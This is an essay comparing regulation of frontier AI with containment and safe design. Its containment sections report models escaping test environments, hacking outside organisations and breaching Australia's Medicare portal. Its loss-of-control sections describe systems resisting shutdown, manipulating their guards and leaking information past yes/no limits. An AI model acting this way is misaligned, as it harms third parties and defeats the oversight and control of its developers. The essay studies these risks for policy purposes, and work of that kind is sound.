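# Regulating advanced AI: the options, their limits, and how they compare with containment and safe design

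## The problem and the three kinds of response

Regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules that a public body can enforce on those who develop, supply or use the most capable AI systems. It is one of three kinds of response that researchers have proposed to the risks of such systems. Containment limits a system from outside, for instance by isolating it from networks or restricting the tools it can use. Safe design means building the system so that its own goals, structure or limited abilities keep it from doing harm. Companies may also promise to test their models or hold back dangerous ones, but these commitments differ from regulation because no public body can compel a company to keep them.

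Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, in which a single model can write text, program, interpret images and operate a computer. Earlier AI programs usually did one job, such as playing chess. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many frontier models now work as agents, which carry out long chains of actions with little human oversight. Older writing tends to use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs at or above the human level across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. A superintelligence would far exceed people in nearly all domains.

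### How a frontier model is made

To build a frontier model, a developer first buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips, which perform simple arithmetic in parallel at very high speed. A data centre powers and cools the chips and links them so closely that they can share one calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

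The developer carries out a training run on this hardware. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. To train a language model, the software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what follows with what actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, and the developer discovers many of them only by testing the model afterwards.

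Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a single run it equals the number of chips, times the useful operations that each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Take round figures, chosen only for illustration: 10,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. The product is

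10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer can estimate the amount of training compute before the run starts, when there is no finished model to test. That is why lawmakers are interested in compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies.

After the initial training run, developers refine the model for particular tasks and let it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from these later techniques, although larger initial runs continued to help.

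The developer then decides who may use the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor customers and withdraw the service. It can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Nobody can recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The developer can also use the model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment matters to regulators because a model can be writing software or doing research before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

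### Why developers and critics expect large-scale harm

The best-documented dangers come from people misusing AI systems. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill equally useful for repairing software and attacking it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models do help, and it is still hard to judge how much the need for materials and laboratory skill holds novices back.

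The more disputed danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey that first appeared in December 2014, describes two routes to it. In the gradual route, businesses and governments hand more and more decisions to machines because machines make them faster and more cheaply, until replacing the machines is no longer practical. The sudden route starts when AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

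A simple calculation shows why the sudden route could look harmless at first. Suppose people and machines share the research, and the machines' part takes almost no time. The speed of progress, relative to the start, is then 1 divided by the human share. Cutting that share from all to half doubles the speed, which a society could probably absorb. Cutting it to 1% makes research about a hundred times as fast. The calculation leaves out the time needed for experiments and chip manufacturing, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

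Neither route requires malice. More computing power and money help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. A capable system with a badly specified goal may therefore gather resources and avoid shutdown to achieve it. Specifying the goal well is hard because human values are numerous, partly unconscious and difficult to state formally. Sotala and Yampolskiy review sceptics who argue that machines will have no particular motive to act against people, that the cleverest people have not consistently held the most authority, and that no known algorithm can improve itself indefinitely. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer the last point by arguing that danger does not depend on unlimited improvement, since software of roughly human ability that can copy itself and coordinate with its copies might already gain a great deal of influence.

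In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. Events later in the year strengthened the concern. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's AI law, reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents show capable agents acting without authorisation, but they fall short of loss of control as defined above because the developers could still stop the systems involved.

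Some of the plainest warnings come from AI developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that sells AI may gain from appearing both powerful and responsible, so such statements deserve some skepticism. Decisions that slow a company's own work are better evidence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported.

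### A map of the responses

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals of their day into societal proposals, external constraints and internal constraints. External constraints correspond to containment, and internal constraints to safe design. Regulation is narrower than the societal category, which contains five options: doing nothing, integrating AI into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, and relinquishing the technology.

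Doing nothing has had serious defenders, most of whom thought AGI was too remote to deserve attention. The survey argued that anyone who ignores the risk entirely must be confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. It compared the risk with that of asteroids, which governments consider worth studying even though one civilisation-threatening impact per 100,000 years means a chance of only about 0.1% in a given century. The survey considered AGI considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century.

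Integration would bring AI systems under the same property and contract law as people. The economist Robin Hanson compared the hoped-for result to retirement, where the old keep their wealth although the young could in principle take it. As a counter-example, the survey cited Britain's working horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because they could compete only at a wage too low to pay for their feed. Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one has no better use for the resources. The survey added that people could not police much more capable systems unaided, so integration would need trustworthy AI to enforce the law and would therefore depend on safe design.

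Proposals to regulate research ranged from review boards, like those that oversee medical experiments, to an international treaty under which states would restrict research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. Some writers wanted governments to fund safety research without restricting development. Others wanted global surveillance. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general, arguing that states have managed to regulate many technologies internationally and that an arms race would be among the worst outcomes. They conceded that the most effective approach "remains unclear".

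They also listed human enhancement, including merging people with machines, as a promising medium-term measure. They valued it mainly as a way to gain time, since purpose-built AI would probably outpace even a human mind running on a computer. They judged relinquishment unworkable because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good.

The survey was more favourable to containment and safe design, with reservations. It counted confinement, which isolates a system from the outside world, among the promising medium-term measures, but described it as a first line of defence that would fail against a system far more intelligent than its guards. The same group included two internal constraints. One was the "oracle", a system that only answers questions, and the other was a set of deliberate weaknesses in a system's goals that would make it easier to control.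 For the long term, the survey considered value learning the most promising approach, though it acknowledged that this might prove intractable. In value learning, a system works out what people value instead of following a list written in advance. The survey considered human-like designs a less reliable alternative.

Their main recommendation was more funding for research into safe AI. But they also observed that a cautious team's precautions do not stop a careless team elsewhere, and that making only some AI systems safe is not enough. This is the strongest reason for a regulator to care about the two technical responses. Each protects the public only as far as developers adopt it, and competition gives developers a motive to loosen constraints that make a product slower or less useful.

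### What regulation needs in order to work

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that effective regulation requires three conditions. Each country must be able to enforce the rules within its borders. Countries must also agree that rules are needed, because a single country that stays out might cause the catastrophe the others are trying to prevent, and restraint by some might even encourage the rest to hurry. Finally, developers must support the rules, since engineers who see a rule as a nuisance will comply with its wording in ways that defeat its purpose.

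The survey also reported that no clear line separates dangerous AGI from ordinary useful software, and that interest groups would lobby over where the law drew one. Bengio and colleagues add a problem of timing, which they call the evidence dilemma. Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves the public exposed.

In 2014 regulation seemed unlikely in the near future because mainstream academic opinion did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Binding laws now exist, including those in California, New York and Illinois compared in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three federal bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) has passed. The strongest systems can work through long tasks on their own. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimated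 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

The third condition looks less hopeless than it did, at least among executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World. It is still unclear how a company's engineers would treat such a law under commercial pressure.

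### The order of decisions

Anyone designing or judging a regulatory regime has to start with what containment and safe design can achieve without law, because that determines what is left for the law to do. The next decisions are which developers and models to cover, and then which duties to impose on them. The milder duties require developers to disclose their activities, admit auditors and pay for harm. Licensing goes further by forbidding an activity until a regulator permits it. To get permission, a developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

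Then regulators have to enforce the rules, first against companies they can identify and locate, and then against developers who hide, work on a small scale or spread their work across many sites. Some of these will be non-participants, meaning developers or states that don't follow the rules because they refuse, act in secret or fall outside any regulator's jurisdiction. Foreign states add the problems of regulatory flight and verification. Regulatory flight is the movement of development or sales to a place with weaker rules. Verification means checking that a party keeps to a rule or treaty without relying on its word. The answers to all these problems determine how much regulation can achieve and how to divide the work between regulation, containment and safe design.

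## What containment and safe design can do without regulation

The case for doing without binding rules depends on developers being able to reliably confine a dangerous system or build one that would not do harm. It also depends on every developer whose systems could cause large-scale harm having its own reasons to use these techniques, and doing so. If both conditions held, binding rules would add cost and little protection.

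### The case for containment, and its price

A developer can add containment to a finished system without understanding how that system reaches its decisions or settling what it ought to value. Containment also gives engineers time to study the system while it has little power to affect anything, and then to repair or discard it.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises four measures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped as "capability control". Boxing restricts a system's physical and informational links to the world. Stunting limits it to inferior hardware or data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous, and incentives make it depend on rewards that people control. Bostrom saw weaknesses in all of them. Incentives, for example, could fail if a very capable system predicted that its operators might not deliver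 the reward.

One philosophical objection is that perfect containment would be pointless. A system is useful only if it affects people, and at the very least somebody has to observe it. What the observers learn can change what they do, so the system already affects the outside world. The observers can also connect the system to the internet, and a system that can communicate might give them reasons to do so, such as a promised cure for a disease. To prevent this, they would have to restrict the information going in as well as coming out, so that the system learned too little about people to influence them. Language model developers gave up that option by training their models on an enormous body of human writing.

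Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that a system could manipulate its operators just by answering open-ended questions. People played the AI in that experiment, so it is better evidence of the weakness of human guards than of what any machine can do. One suggested remedy is to allow only yes-or-no answers. This slows the flow of information but does not stop it, since 20 such answers can carry about a million (2²⁰) different messages. It also makes the system much less useful, because it is inconvenient to get a working program or a drug design one bit at a time.

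The loss of usefulness is also a commercial problem, because customers pay for agents that can browse the web, run software and use company accounts. Each of these permissions is a gap in the containment.

Containment is also likely to become less effective as systems become more capable. The people who design the limits have to anticipate every way around them, while the system needs to find only one they missed. This is why Sotala and Yampolskiy treated confinement as a first line of defence. The case for containing weaker systems still largely holds, and observing them may be the safest way to learn about their successors.

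### Does mathematics rule containment out?

Alfonseca and colleagues went further and argued that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose that a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. To contain it, in the sense that the proof uses, a guard must block R whenever it would harm people and allow it otherwise. The guard therefore needs a checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and always answers correctly whether running R on D would cause harm. The proof shows that no such checker can exist:

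1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, performs some harmful act.
2. HaltHarm causes harm if T stops on I, and causes none if T runs forever.
3. Now give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker answers "harmful", T stops. If it answers "harmless", T never stops.
4. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker does not exist.

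Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs as varied as the world, and that it can carry out at least one harmful act. They also use a related result, Rice's theorem, to argue that no general procedure can determine whether a machine is superintelligent.

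The proof is valid but establishes less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Anyone can predict what a program that prints one sentence and stops will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have formally verified that an operating system was correctly implemented, and a developer could in principle build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

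The definition of containment requires a guard that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one, so a method that gives up usefulness can also avoid the theorem. A more cautious guard could block everything it cannot prove safe. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would not solve the halting problem, because it would also block many harmless programs. Complete isolation is simpler still, since nobody has to predict what a system will do if it cannot act on anything.

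Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that solving problems like epidemics and poverty requires systems too general to verify this way. They may well be right, but this is a claim about what people will want from AI rather than a theorem. They also accept that an approximate checker could have an error rate as small as its designers like, though never zero. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. If a checker misses one harmful act in a million, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a million harmful attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, which a company can accept if it can undo the damage.

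CSER's reply offers limited reassurance about present frontier models. It shows that people could build a capable system whose behaviour they can verify, but developers currently train very large neural networks, whose weights nobody designed to be easy to verify. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even where no theorem rules out predicting them.

### Containment in practice in 2026

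In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. According to Bloomberg, the models in both cases escaped testing environments. On 5 August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. An incident at Meta then came to light as well. On 11 August, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that one outside testing company had reportedly been involved in the incidents at all three developers.

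These failures count heavily against relying on containment alone. Some of the industry's richest developers knew they were testing dangerous abilities when they set the limits or paid specialists to set them. The shared supplier makes the evidence a little harder to interpret. If that company's mistakes explain several of the incidents, the failures are not independent, and better practice there might prevent many repetitions. It would also mean that several frontier developers had depended on the same unreliable supplier.

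The full scale is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September. Some of these may not be breaches, so the figure is better evidence of how much work monitoring involves than of how often containment fails.

A failure can go unnoticed for weeks, as happened in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* dates the breach to June and reports that the agent accessed three government websites. OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, and the Australian government made it public in September. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed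 patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and the prime minister called the hack minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government as well.

The damage was small, but the developer took about two months to learn that anything had gone wrong, and the time containment provides is useful only if someone acts on it. Even then, the developer was not required to tell the victim. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia has since promised one, and the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies.

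Developers could respond by isolating their tests more strictly. AI laboratories and cybersecurity firms were already reconsidering their methods in August, and Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a debate over whether to connect such tests to the internet at all. Offline tests protect outsiders better but may reveal less about how a model will behave once customers connect it to the internet, so developers face a tradeoff between safety and usefulness when they test models as well as when they sell them.

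### Designs meant to be safe in themselves

Safe design aims to make containment unnecessary. Proposals range from systems that act freely on what they have learned about human wishes to systems that may act only when someone can prove the action safe.

Value learning is at the permissive end. The system begins uncertain about what people want and treats their choices and corrections as evidence. Its main attraction is that this uncertainty can give the machine a reason to let people stop it, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose an action has value U to people, and the machine does not know U. The machine gets U if it acts without asking and 0 if it switches itself off. If it asks a person who knows U and stops the action only if it is harmful, it gets whichever of U and 0 is larger, which is never worse than acting without asking or switching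 off.

For example, if the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20, acting regardless is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the machine does better by leaving the decision to the person.

The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain of U, and it shrinks if the person often judges wrongly. Both are realistic possibilities because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences by altering people's brains to give them desires that are easier to satisfy. Nobody has shown how to rule out such outcomes in a system much more capable than its teachers. But value learning would reduce a system's capability only slightly, since the system could still act on its own and would lose only the time it spent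 asking.

An oracle gives up more, because it only answers questions and leaves any action to a person. That arrangement would guarantee only that the system takes no direct action. Its answers might still mislead or persuade, and a malicious user could ask it for a plan of attack. The restriction is also easy to undo. An oracle becomes part of an agent when a program repeatedly asks it for the next step and carries out each answer. Oracles alone can't do most of the long, unsupervised tasks that customers now buy AI systems for, so their owners have a strong motive to build such a program.

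Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a more elaborate non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that current training produces agents with unintended goals because it rewards models for imitating and pleasing people. A Scientist AI would only try to explain what it observes. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would answer questions by weighing the theories by the evidence for them. It could also serve as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high.

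Weighting theories by their probability matters because it takes unlikely ones into account. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being true and implies a 0.1% risk of harm from some action, while a rival theory has a 10% chance and implies a 20% risk. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action.

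If it worked, a Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone. Nobody has shown that developers can train such a system at the scale of a frontier model, that its probabilities would be accurate in unfamiliar situations, or that training would leave it without hidden goals. On its own, it could do research but not run a business. Using it as a guardrail for an agent would allow the agent to do more, but would require extra computing and block some harmless actions.

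*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for the strongest assurance. Its framework has three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. In some versions, the proof would establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. The undecidability result does not rule out such a proof, because the developer needs to prove something about only one system and can design that system to make the proof easier.

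Every such proof depends on its model of the world. A proof that a controller will keep a chemical plant below a certain temperature is very useful because engineers understand heat and pressure well. There is no comparable model of how people will react to an AI system's advice, and no agreed formula for harm to a society. The framework therefore looks most useful for narrow tasks in well-understood settings. A developer who insisted on a proof for everything would have to give up most of what a general-purpose model can do.

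### How well current methods work

The models on sale in 2026 use none of these designs in full. Developers rely mainly on alignment training, in which they show a model examples of good conduct and reward the answers that people or other models rate highly. This training makes models far more helpful and less likely to assist with obvious crimes. Regulators need to know whether it still works when a capable agent meets an obstacle or when someone tries to bypass the training.

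The incidents suggest that it often does not. But a test of hacking skill asks the model to attack something, and the model may attack a real target because it believes the target is part of the exercise. That mistake is dangerous, but it does not prove that the model had adopted a goal of its own. The Medicare breach is more troubling evidence about alignment, because the agent broke into a website while doing a research task. Nobody has published how many comparable tasks agents completed without incident, so these cases cannot give a failure rate.

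Safeguards against misuse have a similar record. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested four AI platforms and obtained usable information for planning attacks from each in less than 12 hours. The trials were too few for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Alignment training is worth having, but as long as models can often distinguish tests from real use, nobody can certify from the outside that it has succeeded.

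### Why developers might not use a safe design

Even if a safe design worked, developers would still have to adopt it, and those who did would make sacrifices. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a careful company may spend money on testing and research, accept lower performance, decide not to build some products, and lose the advantage of being first.

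Companies also have reasons to be careful without new rules. Customers prefer safe products, accidents damage reputations, and victims can sue. Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and many of the people it might harm are not its customers, so they have no say in which model is bought.

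*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

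A large µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins. Since all the teams are alike, each wins with probability 1/n, and the cost is ε/n. The two balance when

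s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

Information changes the result. When teams know only their own capability x, each chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. When everyone's capability is public, what matters is the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety at s − Δ, where s is the leader's. It gains by doing so unless s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), the value to it of the leader's success. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e and no higher. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 2:

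| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all three rows. The exception is at much higher values of µ when teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take safety risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This is a problem for proposals that developers publish what their systems can do, although the model includes only the effect of that information on rivals, not its value to regulators and the public.

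The teams gain nothing when they all cut corners, which is the most useful lesson for a regulator. Suppose five teams with e = 1 know nobody's capability. If all of them choose complete safety, each has a one-in-five chance of success, worth 0.2. In equilibrium they all choose s = 0.4. Each still wins one time in five, but the winner's project now usually ends in disaster, so the expected value falls to 0.08. Every team would be better off under a rule that bound them all, but none can do better by acting alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, mergers and shared research as ways to avoid this outcome.

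### When rules help and when they only slow things down

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It models a race that lasts W rounds of development, with a small benefit b in each round and a large prize B at the end. A safe developer bears a cost c each round. An unsafe one avoids that cost and works s times as fast, but it faces a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out its gains. In each round, someone may also discover the unsafe work, with probability p_fo, and the developer then earns nothing for that round. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium, and some of them start safe and then imitate their rival's last move.

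In an early race, the prize is close and the benefits of each round hardly matter. Measure payoffs in units of B/W, the prize per round. Two safe developers share the prize and get ½ each. Two unsafe ones finish faster but may lose everything, so each expects (1 − p_r)s/2. Safe development is better for the group when ½ is the larger of these, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Developers will not necessarily choose it. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and expects (1 − p_r)s, while the safe one gets almost nothing. Safe behaviour tends to spread only if it does better on average against both kinds of rival, or ½ + 0 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2. That requires

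p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, setbacks are so likely that developers choose safety on their own. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, speed benefits the group more than setbacks hurt it, and a safety rule would only delay the benefits. Rules help in the dilemma zone between the two thresholds. At p_r = 0.6, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each. But an unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 0.6, so both are tempted to be unsafe. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears.

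In a late race, the prize is so distant that the earnings from each round matter more. Safe behaviour then usually spreads without help. But when setbacks are unlikely, developers may be more careful than is good for the group, so Han and colleagues recommend weaker monitoring to encourage risk-taking.

Their calculation depends heavily on who bears the losses. Han and colleagues first assume that a setback hurts only the unsafe developer, then extend the model to losses shared among the racers. The public does not appear in it. Suppose that a setback also does outsiders harm equal to h times what two safe developers would earn together. The group should then prefer safety when 1 > (1 − p_r)s − p_r h, or

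p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h).

With s = 1.5, the threshold is the original 33% when h = 0, about 4% when h = 10, and about 0.5% when h = 100. The argument for leaving developers alone is therefore reasonable for products whose failures mostly hurt their makers, but weak for systems that could kill large numbers of people.

Both models simplify in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards its rivals and that one winner decides everything. Han and colleagues assume that the length of the race is fixed, although accidents might lengthen it. They also treat general AI as the prize of a single race, although it may need many separate advances. Nobody has measured p_r, e or µ for real developers, so we can use the models to identify which facts matter but not to predict a disaster.

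Askell and colleagues question whether being first in AI development brings a lasting advantage. Companies that follow a pioneer can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. If these benefits outweigh the advantage of being first, companies have less reason to rush. AI development may also be an ongoing race to stay ahead, with no final prize. In such a race, companies would still feel pressure to cut corners as long as being first brought at least a moderate advantage and the leaders remained close together. The pressure would ease if one company got far ahead, but the public would then depend on that company's judgement.

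The evidence for a close race in 2026 is mixed, since some developers have paused or delayed their work. A voluntary pause protects the public only while rivals also wait or are too far behind to take the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster depends entirely on the winner's precautions, so a rule has to bind every developer with a realistic chance of finishing first.

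## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

A rule meant to bind every developer with a realistic chance of building a dangerous system needs a test, called a trigger, to identify those developers. Only developers that meet the trigger take on the law's duties. Without a trigger, a student who trains a small network at home would owe the same reports as Google, or officials would have to decide case by case whom to pursue.

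In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out criteria for a good legal definition. It should cover the cases that need regulating and leave out the rest. It should be easy to apply, understandable without technical training, and flexible enough to allow for technical change. Developers should know before training starts whether the rules will apply to them, because some duties concern training. Anderljung and colleagues found no definition that fully satisfied them.

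### The missing border between ordinary and dangerous AI

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that governments could draw a workable line between AGI and narrow AI, which does one job. They were building an open-source AGI system and believed the two differ in kind, but they could not turn the difference into a rigorous test. They asked at what level of intelligence a government would ban a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had met largely to devise such tests and reached no definitive conclusion.

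This is a strong argument against a law that tries to define general intelligence, but a weaker one against a law based on something measurable that tends to accompany danger. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although platforms don't suddenly become more dangerous at that number. Such a threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful, provided that it continues to track the danger closely and officials can change it.

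Most proposals use one of four triggers, or some combination of them:

| Trigger | What the regulator must know | When it can know | How the trigger fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the model and its training data, or records of chip use | Before training | Some capable models need little compute, and developers can dispute what counts |
| Tested capability | The results of reliable tests for dangerous abilities | During or after training | Tests miss abilities, or developers choose easy tests |
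| The developer | The company's spending or revenue | Before or during each year | Small developers escape, and large ones can spread spending among affiliates |
| The use | Who uses the system, and for what | Once somebody puts it to use | Users hide what they do, and some dangers arise earlier |

### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D), where a token is a word or part of a word:

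training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the software calculates how to adjust it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the 10²⁵ line in the EU's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ line in US state laws and bills. The figures are realistic, since Meta published similar ones for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

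Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best trigger for regulation before training starts. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount of compute without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, assuming a rather low rental price for chips. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold, without improving its methods, ends up with a weaker model.

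However, compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, which usually gives it more abilities, which usually make it riskier, but none of these steps is reliable. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

It is also not obvious which operations to count. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate artificial training data and to refine the model after its initial training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial run, partly because refinement usually took about 1% as much compute and because other companies may refine the same model many times. The first reason has weakened. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total, and many expected the share to grow (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based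 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). If an initial run takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cover the model only if later training counts.

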